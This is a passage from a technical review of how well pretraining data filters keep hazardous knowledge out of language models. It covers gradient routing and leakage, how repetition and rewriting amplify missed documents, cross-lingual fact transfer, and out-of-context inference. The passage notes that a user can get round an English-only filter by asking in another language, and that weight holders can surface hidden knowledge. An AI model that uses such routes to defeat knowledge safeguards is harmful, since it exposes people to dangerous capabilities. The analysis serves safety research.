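If $\beta$ is 0, as for the gibberish backdoor, a tenfold larger corpus requires a tenfold lower miss rate. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the miss rate must fall about threefold. If $\beta$ is 1, the current miss rate remains low enough. Gu and colleagues' figures give an estimated $\beta$ of about $-0.15$, in which case the miss rate would have to fall slightly faster than the corpus grows.

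### What labelling errors do to a filter

Rathi and Radford measured how labeling errors weaken a filter. They took their best classifier's token labels and flipped a random fraction between medical and non-medical. For each level of error, they filtered the corpus with the altered labels and trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. They reported the compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model takes than an unfiltered one to reach the same loss on medical text.

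A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases did progressively less additional damage. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens before any flipping. By the researchers' formula, flipping 5% of the labels raises that to about 15%.

This supports the worry that small filtering errors matter, but it doesn't test whether a constant number of misses is enough. A fixed error rate leaves more medical text in a larger corpus, so the effects of the number and the share of misses are hard to separate. The flipped labels also restored scattered words, whereas a document filter would let through whole pages.

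Rathi and Radford's remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes more text. In one set of runs, they removed up to half of all tokens. More aggressive filters came closer to eliminating medical ability, but they also made the models somewhat worse at everything else. Raising recall from 99.875% to 99.9875% this way could mean discarding a great deal of harmless text to catch the last few harmful pages.

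### Confining what the filter misses

Gradient routing, an alternative to filtering, leaves the target documents in the training data but steers what the model learns from them into a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Cloud and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking.

For every batch of text, the model first makes its predictions, and the training software then calculates the gradient, the direction in which each parameter should shift. The developer can intervene at either stage:

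1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target domain. In their experiment with Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer and one of its 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another.
2. A classifier sorts the documents into those that clearly belong to the target domain, those that clearly don't, and a large group that it leaves unlabelled.
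3. When the model reads a clear target document, it uses all its parameters to make predictions. The software then sets the gradient to zero everywhere outside the reserved part, so only that part learns from the document.
4. When the model reads a clearly harmless document, the software switches the reserved part off. The rest of the model learns to work without it.
5. The model trains on unlabelled documents in the ordinary way, with every parameter free to change.
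6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Target documents that the classifier missed are in the unlabelled group, so they could change any parameter, but in practice they mostly change the reserved ones. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in Spanish, it contributes much of the model's prediction of Spanish text, labelled or not, and so receives much of the correction. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked for it by feeding a trained model Spanish stories with no intervention, and found proportionally larger gradients in the reserved part. But the other parameters also received sizable gradients, so the size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation.

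To measure how much still escapes, the researchers defined leakage. They trained ordinary models with varying amounts of Spanish to learn how much Spanish text produces a given loss. They then looked up the loss of a model trained with gradient routing, after deletion, on that scale. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, the classifier had missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The model ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Its leakage was therefore

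$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067.$$

Ordinary filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from missed text as it would from any other.

Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, regardless of how much of the Spanish was unlabelled. At 64 million parameters, it was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The part reserved for Spanish was the same size in every model, so larger models confined Spanish better with a smaller proportion of their parameters.

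If leakage is $L$, the tolerable number of misses rises from $N$ to $N/L$, and the recall requirement loosens to

$$\text{recall} \geq 1 - \frac{N}{L H}.$$

At a leakage of 0.0067, a developer who could tolerate 250 missed documents under filtering could tolerate about 37,000. The required recall would drop to about 81% for 200,000 beekeeping documents and 98% for 2,000,000. If leakage kept falling as fast as $H$ grew, the required recall would stop rising. But the measurements cover only very small models, over an eightfold range of sizes, and they concern a language, which differs from the surrounding text much more clearly than one science differs from another.

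Shilov and colleagues also tried a harder separation, removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reported the share of training compute that the model had in effect lost on each kind of text. Their method removed more biology than a filter that dropped biology articles, with a loss of 99% against 95%, but it did more damage to other subjects. The model lost about 5% on general subjects, which the filter did not harm, and 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, compared with 7% for the filter. With a stricter filter that also removed those subjects, the loss on them was 67%.

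A related method has worked in a larger model, with many more labels missing. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe GRAM, which adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject. They trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, including small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In one test they labelled only half the training data. GRAM used and updated all its modules on the unlabelled half, while ordinary filtering had to treat that half as harmless.

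On the subjects they were meant to lack, the filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. For GRAM the figure was 60%. Some of the remaining performance is general language ability, which no filter removes. In a simpler experiment on children's stories, even a model filtered with complete labels did as well on one withheld topic as an unfiltered model does after 65% of its training.

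Roland and colleagues also attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, though they have not tested that explanation directly. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with complete labels, but tested missing labels at only one size. It is therefore unknown whether the fall in leakage that Shilov and colleagues saw continues in models large enough to be dangerous.

Absorption should also depend on which documents the classifier misses. The unlabelled Spanish stories were much like the labelled ones, but in the beekeeping example the filter catches nearly all the articles and misses many forum threads. The reserved parameters would therefore specialize mainly in the language of articles, and a thread in everyday words might change the rest of the model instead. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to this case, since biology also turns up in articles about other subjects, but the researchers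 did not measure leakage there.

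## Does repeating the training data amplify what the filter missed?

The estimates so far assume that a model reads each document once. Developers often train models on the same text several times, which also repeats the documents that the filter missed. If the filter misses four documents that state a beekeeping fact, the model reads that fact 16 times over four epochs and 160 times over 40. How much the model gains from the repetition depends on how far apart the repeats are and whether the text changes between them.

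### Why developers repeat text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. Repeating text is an old practice. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) lists 40 epochs (passes through the training data) for BERT, an early Google language model, though most later large models were trained on their text only once.

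Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarized their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text, $D'$:

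$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^*$ is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 40 passes are equivalent to one pass over about 15 times as much. More repetition can't raise this above 16 times.

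The table below applies this discount to the four residual documents. The accuracies come from the same assumed logarithmic curve as before, which is based on Gaber and colleagues' 360-million-parameter model.

| Epochs | Exposures to the fact | Equivalent in new documents | Accuracy if every exposure counts fully | Accuracy with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 59% | 59% |
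| 10 | 40 | 31 | 67% | 65% |
| 40 | 160 | 60 | 80% | 71% |

On this curve, a model that reads the unfiltered corpus once reaches 82%, so 40 epochs would undo much of the filter's effect. But the values in the lower rows are probably too high, because the curve comes from texts that stated each fact in hundreds of different ways.

Repeating the training data can't bring back a fact if the filter removed every document that stated it. With 99.9% recall and independent misses, the filter completely removes about 82% of facts that were each stated in 200 documents. High recall is therefore worth more when a developer plans to train for many epochs.

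### The gaps between exposures

Training on a corpus four times takes four times as many tokens, so the fact appears no more often per token. Frequency matters as well as the number of exposures, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times each into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models with 8 billion parameters memorized text less well from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger.

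Experiments with small corpora show that repeating a whole corpus can greatly increase what a model memorizes, even though each document's frequency in the training data stays the same. But Kim and colleagues, for example, used only 200 million tokens, so the model saw each document again after another 200 million. Chang and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model completely forgets a document within 90 to 760 billion tokens, long before the document would come back in a corpus of 15 trillion. To avoid excessive memorization, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recommends making each epoch at least as long as the period over which a model retains what it has read.

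However, developers rarely repeat all their data equally. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mixture that repeats the best text and the machine-written text for several epochs and leaves out large pools of medium-quality text. Suppose the filter missed four beekeeping articles, and they belong to a top tier that the model reads ten times in a run of 15 trillion tokens. The fact then comes up every 375 billion tokens on average, instead of about every 4 trillion. At that spacing, a model with 7 billion parameters might still retain something from the previous exposure.

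Repeating some documents more than others could reduce the model's exposure to forum threads that the filter missed, because a developer who ranks them as mediocre may drop them altogether. It would increase that exposure if the developer values the threads for their questions and answers and so repeats them more.

Repetition also ensures that the model sees every residual document late in training. The last quarter of a four-epoch run includes all of them, while the last quarter of a single pass includes only about one in four. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of a run, the final model had not memorized them. Inserting all the texts in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them evenly across the run.

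Whether repetition is worse depends on what the developer would otherwise have trained on. If the developer added three times as much new text of the same kind, the filter would miss about 12 more documents stating the fact. Each would word it differently, so together they would probably teach the model more than rereading the first four. If the new text were computer code, it would add no documents about beekeeping, so repetition would probably be worse.

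### How many epochs a model can use

Too much repetition makes a model worse, which limits how often a developer will show it the residual documents. The model overfits, meaning it learns the exact wording of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained an 800-million-parameter model on a mixture in which 10% of the tokens came from a small set of text repeated 100 times. It did about as well as a model half its size. They suspect that memorizing the repeated text used up much of its capacity.

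Muennighoff and colleagues' formula leaves this damage out, since repeated text can lose value in it but never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form it is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a fitted constant. Larger models pay a higher penalty for each repeat. For 500 million tokens of text and a fixed amount of compute, a fuller version of the formula favored a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs. The older formula favored 950 million parameters and seven epochs. When the researchers trained both, the larger model predicted new text better.

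Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the same trend when they mixed a small specialized corpus with general web text. For biomedical text, the best of the seven repetition counts they tried fell from 12 to 8 as the model grew from 200 million to 520 million parameters. But they mention another study that kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that the best count rose slightly with model size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, concludes that larger datasets tolerate more passes. On the evidence from small corpora, a larger model would see each document the filter missed fewer times, though it would learn more from each exposure.

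Developers can postpone overfitting with weight decay, which continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced their penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. Even then, the best number of epochs was 16 for their two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

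Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Their best combination of methods needed about one-fifth as much text as the standard approach to reach the same loss. If that gain applied equally to rare facts, a model would learn as much from four residual documents as it now does from about 20, but nobody has shown that it does. However, the individual models in the best groups trained for more epochs with less weight decay, so each fit its training text more closely, including the residual documents.

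Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared a heavily filtered web corpus with the corpus ten times larger from which it came. With weight decay adjusted, ten epochs on the smaller corpus gave better results than one epoch on the larger. This suggests that a developer could also filter dangerous subjects more strictly, repeat the remaining data, and still expose the model to those subjects less often. In the beekeeping example, a filter with 99.9% recall leaves an average of 2 exposures to a fact over ten epochs, compared with 4 over a single epoch with 98% recall.

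Some models tolerate far more repetition. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, whereas a standard model always predicts the next token. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and it overtook a standard model trained on the same code. Over that many epochs, four documents that the filter missed would produce about 600 exposures. This tolerance may not require a diffusion model. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that standard models can do as well with similar random deletions and weight decay.

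Hiding different tokens on each pass changes what the model has to predict from the same page. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) tested a related idea with book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times in training. A standard model's ability to recite the excerpts rose quickly and then leveled off. A second model saw each copy cut into pieces at different points and rearranged. It learned more slowly at first, but its recitation kept rising steadily with the number of copies. Both models could recite only about 1% or less of the passages tested, even though a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage exactly was enough to count.

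### Rewriting removes the limit on identical text

A model learns less from each repeat of the same text. Training reduces the model's prediction errors, and once it can predict a page's wording, little error remains, even if it can't use the facts on the page. A new explanation of the same facts contains words the model can't yet predict, so the model keeps learning.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this with scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that their models had never seen. When trained with small batches, a model with 7 billion parameters improved at drawing inferences from a document for about 20 identical exposures, then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. With larger batches, the decline largely disappeared, as did most of the advantage of paraphrasing. This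 may explain why Chang and colleagues, who used large batches, found less benefit from rewording than Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small ones.

Rewriting the material in new formats helped even with large batches. Lee and colleagues had a language model turn each document into a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model under its original settings, using the same amount of text about the documents in each condition. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after 100 training steps, each of which included that text.

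| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Only the new explanations | 42.3% | 50.9% |

A hundred training steps on the original wording barely improved the model's inferences, so exposure counts for repeated text overstate the danger. Training on explanations of the text, written by a rewriting model, removed much of the protection that this weak effect provides. The explanations did little for a model with 1 billion parameters, but their benefit grew with model size up to 32 billion, the largest tested. The rewriting model didn't need to be strong, since its knowledge and size made no clear difference.

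Developers already rewrite text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a 486-billion-token dataset of rephrased web pages. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each document many times as an encyclopedia article, and training repeats both the originals and the rewrites. If a developer made ten rewrites of each of the four residual documents and trained for four epochs, the fact would appear 176 times in training, in 44 different texts. On the curve used above, the trained model's accuracy would be about 80%, almost as high as after one epoch on the unfiltered corpus.

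Most mixtures would include fewer than ten rewrites per document. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of over a thousand models, in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. A 30% share is less than half a token of rewriting for each original token. But this average is a poor guide to how often the documents the filter missed are rewritten if the developer chooses what to rewrite based on what the model hasn't learned. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that does this. Once repetition stops helping, the method trains the rewriting program to produce text about whatever the model hasn't yet learned. Such a method might single out the rare facts that a filter has almost removed.

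Developers can reduce this risk by filtering both before and after rewriting. The first pass keeps residual documents from multiplying. The second can catch target knowledge that the rewriting model adds from its own training, and may catch documents that the first missed. For example, a beekeeping thread rewritten as an encyclopedia article would contain the technical terms that a keyword filter matches.

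### The pressure to remove nothing

Most filtering of web text is for quality rather than safety. Developers remove spam, badly extracted pages and other text that they expect to make the model worse. Mohri tested whether quality filters still help when compute is plentiful. The experiment compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. For the smallest models, most of the filtered versions were better. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample overtook all five after enough training.

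Larger samples needed more passes before the unfiltered text beat the filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, but about ten over a sample of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri extrapolated from these trends to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimated that the raw text would beat one widely used filter, RefinedWeb, at around $10^{30}$ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ that Mohri gives for the largest pretraining runs, and ten times the amount projected by 2030 in a forecast the study cites. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text.

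The result doesn't mean that filters for dangerous subjects will stop working. A quality filter fails if the removed text would have improved the model. A hazard filter removes text because the model would learn from it, so evidence that large models learn even from poor text strengthens the case for removing dangerous pages. Mohri measured success by average loss on general text, which barely depends on whether a model knows one small subject.

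Hazard filters also remove much less text. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged about 8% of documents, while RefinedWeb discarded 87% of the tokens in Mohri's sample. If the flagged documents are of average length, a developer who drops them all can replace the lost volume by repeating about 9% of the rest, with almost no loss in performance by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The same researchers found that adding code can help as much as doubling the natural text, even on language tasks. A developer can't replace the lost knowledge as easily when the filter also removes harmless text on subjects close to the target domain, such as insect biology.

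Mohri's result nevertheless gives developers a commercial reason to question every removal. If even junk improves a large model, removing the harmless documents that a filter flags by mistake makes the model worse, and a company that does so for safety may fall slightly behind a competitor that doesn't. More than half of what O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged in testing was harmless. This commercial pressure favors precise filters, even if they miss somewhat more harmful documents.

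Abandoning quality filters would also leave hazard filters with more documents to screen. Without RefinedWeb's filtering, a corpus would be nearly eight times larger. If the number of beekeeping documents rose in proportion and recall stayed at 98%, about 31 statements of the example fact would survive instead of four. Recall would probably fall too, because the restored pages are messier than the scientific papers on which O'Brien and colleagues based their blocklist. Many also aren't in English. A filter that kept only English pages removed more than 70% of Mohri's sample.

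## Does knowledge carry over between languages and formats?

A filter built for English prose misses much of the web. An English list of beekeeping terms would match almost nothing on an Arabic page about bees, and it can't detect the labels in a photograph of a hive. If a model stored each fact once, in a form independent of language, it could learn from one unfiltered source what the filter removed from all the English pages. If it stores what it learns from Arabic text separately from what it learns from English text, the Arabic pages weaken the filter less, at least for questions asked in English.

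How much carries over depends on the kind of knowledge. Skills such as long division and concepts such as pheromones appear in texts in every language, so a model has many chances to connect them. A rare fact, such as the name of the person who founded a county's beekeeping association, may appear in only one language.

Models can learn skills from very little text. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from small bits of French in its English training pages. Rathi and Radford take this as evidence that a model can learn from a few words inside an unrelated document. But the example is weaker evidence about isolated facts, because basic French is a skill, and French shares an alphabet and many words with English.

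### Invented facts in two languages

Gaber and colleagues measured the sharing of facts directly. They trained models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic, or half English and half Russian, and mixed in their invented facts. They split the facts into 16 groups, one for every combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They also respelled the invented names in each alphabet, so that even the names had no tokens in common. After training, they fitted a straight line to the models' accuracy on questions in one language:

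$$\text{accuracy} = c + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of exposures in the language of the question, $N_B$ is the number in the other language, and $c$ is a constant. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ measures how useful an exposure in the other language is compared with one in the language of the question, with 100% meaning they are equally useful. The table gives the average of both directions.

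| Training languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not tested |
| English and a copy of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English ones | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, with Russian words mapped to English ones | 23.3% | not tested |

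In the ordinary English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, a hundred exposures to a fact in one language helped about as much as one exposure in the other, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slightly negative values are also noise. Yet the same model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so something useful other than facts did transfer between the languages.

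The copied-English experiment shows why. The researchers copied every English token and gave the copy a different number, creating two "languages" with the same grammar and vocabulary but no shared tokens. Almost no knowledge carried over between them, even when both used the same documents. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. When the researchers forced each token and its copy to share 20% of their embeddings, the score was 8.6%, and at 50% it was 82.7%. When each pair only started with identical embeddings, the embeddings diverged during training and the final score was 78.6%.

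Scores for real languages improved when the researchers replaced each Arabic or Russian word with its English dictionary equivalent but kept the original word order and grammar. The words had to match in meaning, since the Arabic score fell to 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%. Two common remedies, mixing languages within a document and training the model to represent parallel passages similarly, reached only 2.2% and 2.5%.

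The rise from 0.9% to 5.9% in the larger model is weak evidence of growth with scale. The researchers trained each configuration only once. Their second estimate, which used a curve that levels off as real learning does, put the ordinary English–Arabic score at 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. That curve fitted the data better, but they trust it less because changes in one of its parameters can offset changes in another.

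Suppose an English filter leaves four English statements of a beekeeping fact and 200 Arabic ones. If each Arabic statement is worth 5.9% of an English one, the 200 add the equivalent of about 12 English statements, a serious addition to the original four. At 0.9% they add about two, and on the second estimate less than one. Arabic and Russian are also hard cases for transfer because neither shares a script with English, so a gap in a filter's coverage of Spanish or German could matter more. A gap could also matter more for a model that reads raw bytes instead of tokens, since it would have no separate vocabulary for each language. Gaber and colleagues did not test this.

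### Deleting facts from one language

An experiment with real facts more closely resembles a filter that covers only one language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian. They first deleted 500 facts from the Persian text but left the English text unchanged. After training, they asked the model about those facts in Persian, with four plausible wrong answers alongside each right one.

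With the full Persian corpus, the model got 46.6% right. When the researchers deleted every sentence that named a fact's subject, accuracy fell to 32.4%, compared with 26.0% for the English model that had seen no Persian. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower accuracy. The model recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy, and the recovery was concentrated in facts it knew in English. It answered 40% of those correctly in Persian, compared with 24% of the facts it got wrong in English.

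A lighter deletion removed only sentences that named both the subject and the answer, which cut 0.6% of the text instead of 8.5%. Accuracy fell only to 40.0%. The researchers suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighboring sentences. A filter that removes only individual statements of a fact may therefore leave much of the same information elsewhere in the document.

Facts carried over from English only if their subjects were very common in the English text. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times barely carried over. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model could recall in the other language 46 to 51% of the facts it could recall in English.

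In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by following OLMo-7B through its training on mostly English text. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in which each fact's subject and answer appeared together. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer, whatever the language.

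The model answered some questions correctly even though the fact was rare in the question's language, including 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers mainly to transfer from English. Most of the transfer happened early, with the model getting over 60% of these facts right in Arabic, Greek and Korean within the first 20,000 training steps, about 5% of the run. But these facts were concentrated in relations such as continent and religion, which have few possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Languages written in the Latin script benefited across a wider range of facts.

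Both studies looked at transfer out of English, the language with the most text. If a filter covers only English, the model would have to do the reverse, learning the fact from languages with less text and transferring it into English. If frequency in the source language limits transfer, that direction should usually be harder.

### Does transfer grow with model size?

Comparisons of finished models cover a wider range of sizes but don't control the training text. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, with each question translated into the other 11. Its transfer score is the share of facts a model knows in the source language that it can also give in another. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, the score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase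 in size added only about seven points. Larger models still answered more questions correctly in both languages, mostly because they knew more facts in the source language. So as models grow, they can learn more facts from text a filter missed in one language and give them in another, even if the rate of transfer stays flat.

The best model in that test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 65%. That can be consistent with the tiny values that Gaber and colleagues measured, because those values describe a single exposure and a fact may be repeated many times. If a foreign exposure is worth 5.9% of a native one, stating a fact 1,000 times in Arabic is equivalent to stating it 59 times in English, which may be enough for a correct answer. Some of the facts had probably also appeared in other languages outside Wikipedia.

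Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, argue that the transfer score overstates how well knowledge carries over in models that have learned more facts, because a well-learned fact is easier to retrieve in any language. They asked each question ten times per language and fitted $t = m s$, where $s$ and $t$ are the success rates in the source and target languages. A slope $m$ of 1 means the model does equally well in both. The transfer score rose from 53.5% for OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters to 61% for the one with 120 billion, but $m$ stayed at about 0.82.

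They applied this measure to 20 models from 2024 to 2026, with one benchmark for each kind of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | Test | Median $m$, older to newer models | Mean $m$, same script | Mean $m$, different script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | School mathematics | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Concepts | Academic multiple-choice questions | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Specific facts | *ECLeKTic* | No clear improvement | 0.79 | 0.62 |

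On the concept questions, $m$ also grew with size, from 0.58 in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.77 in the one with 27 billion. On specific facts, it leveled off in the same family. Growth with scale is therefore well supported for skills and concepts, but not for facts. Individual slopes have wide margins of error, roughly 10 to 30%, so slow growth could have gone undetected. Some of the newer models' success may also come from having seen the test questions in training.

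Other evidence suggests that transfer grows somewhat with model size. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models consistently transferred more knowledge about films and sports, with diminishing returns, while transfer of knowledge about music was high at every size. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that larger models gain more from training on a related language and are harmed less by training on a distant one. But it measured general language modelling, and Gaber and colleagues' results show that this can improve without any sharing of facts.

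### Models that reason or translate

A model that reasons before answering could, in principle, translate a question into the language in which it learned the fact. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five such models, which nearly always reason in English whatever the language of the question. The models were still 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to be right when the question used the same script as the fact's source language. Asking in the source language itself made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for script and for each model's general ability in a language.

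Models have trouble carrying knowledge between languages partly because they don't always recognize respelled names. Starting a model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the rest. Training two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have been respelled also helped modestly, raising one model's overall accuracy on *ECLeKTic* from 18.1% to 18.9%.

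Longer reasoning helps somewhat. Bajpai and colleagues tested two Gemini models with and without it and found better transfer with longer reasoning on all three benchmarks, including the one for facts. The models often used 15 to 20% more tokens on questions in the target language, but they didn't visibly translate whole questions first.

Explicit translation did badly in an older test. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions whose parts were in different languages. Mistral-7B scored 49.5% after seeing worked examples in English, but 42.3% after seeing examples in which the question was translated before being answered. The models sometimes translated the question without answering it, and this failure is weak evidence about today's reasoning models.

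Further training worked better. Chua and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text in a mixture of five languages, with no apparent mention of Harry Potter, and the models then did better on a Harry Potter quiz, even in languages outside the mixture. Models apparently hold some knowledge that they can't retrieve when asked in another language. Anyone with a model's weights could make more of that knowledge accessible without having any documents from the target domain.

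A user can also help the model recall a fact by giving it hints. When Goldman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, its transfer score was 62% without hints, 70% when the prompt named the source language, and 76% when the prompt gave the source article's title. The score was 96% when the prompt included the foreign-language passage itself.

The simplest way for someone to get around a filter they suspect covered only English is to ask the question in Arabic and have the model translate the answer, which doesn't require facts to transfer between languages. Models can already translate; in Chua and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 came close to Google Translate. Weak transfer of facts therefore protects against ordinary questions in English much better than against a determined user. A developer who wants protection against both has to filter every language in the corpus.

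### From documents to questions, code and images

Within one language, models easily apply facts learned from one kind of text to another. Gaber and colleagues' models learned the invented facts from ordinary documents and could answer exam-style questions about them. But models often fail when a question reverses the statement they learned.

Tables and code are probably more like prose than like a foreign language. A program that schedules hive inspections might state in a comment that a queen bee emerges 16 days after the egg is laid. The comment uses the same English tokens as an article, so the knowledge doesn't have to carry over between separate vocabularies. A keyword filter would catch the comment if it contained enough listed terms. The filter could miss a bare column of numbers under abbreviated headings, but a model would also have more trouble learning what those numbers meant.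 The experiments on invented facts did not include either case.

Images are further from prose, and a text filter can't inspect a scanned page or a diagram unless software first extracts the words. Gaber and colleagues tested only text, but they suggest that models which handle several media may fail to connect them, much as their own models failed to connect two copies of English. The comparison is imperfect because developers commonly train such models on captioned images, which pair a picture with words that have the same meaning. Gaber and colleagues' bilingual models had no such pairs, because the researchers made sure that no English document also appeared in Arabic translation. If captions do connect images to text, a model could learn a fact from a diagram that the filter never examined and then state it in prose.

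## Can a model infer facts that its training data never state?

A model can translate a fact, or read it off a diagram, only if some training document contains it. If the model can infer the fact from other documents, a filter could remove every document that contains it and still fail to keep the model from learning it.

Suppose a corpus refers to Paris only as "City 50337", and a filter removes every page that gives the city's real name. Other pages still give its distances from Sydney, Santiago and Kinshasa. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known point. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and the third distance shows which one is correct, so the city can be identified as Paris even though no page in the corpus identifies it.

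Out-of-context reasoning means drawing such a conclusion from facts that the model learned in training and that are not in the prompt. With in-context learning, the prompt would list the distances. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the model would first write down the distances it learned and then work out the location step by step. Researchers usually test out-of-context reasoning by making the model answer immediately, so that it can't write out intermediate steps.

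### Recovering a hidden city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with five cities identified only by number. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short questions and answers per city. The answers gave distances and compass directions, mostly to known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances. When they asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which of five dishes was common in a numbered city, it put 57% of its probability on the right one, even though the others came from nearby countries.

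The model did no better than a baseline when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning. They infer that the model had already worked out the cities during training and did not derive them from recalled distances when asked.

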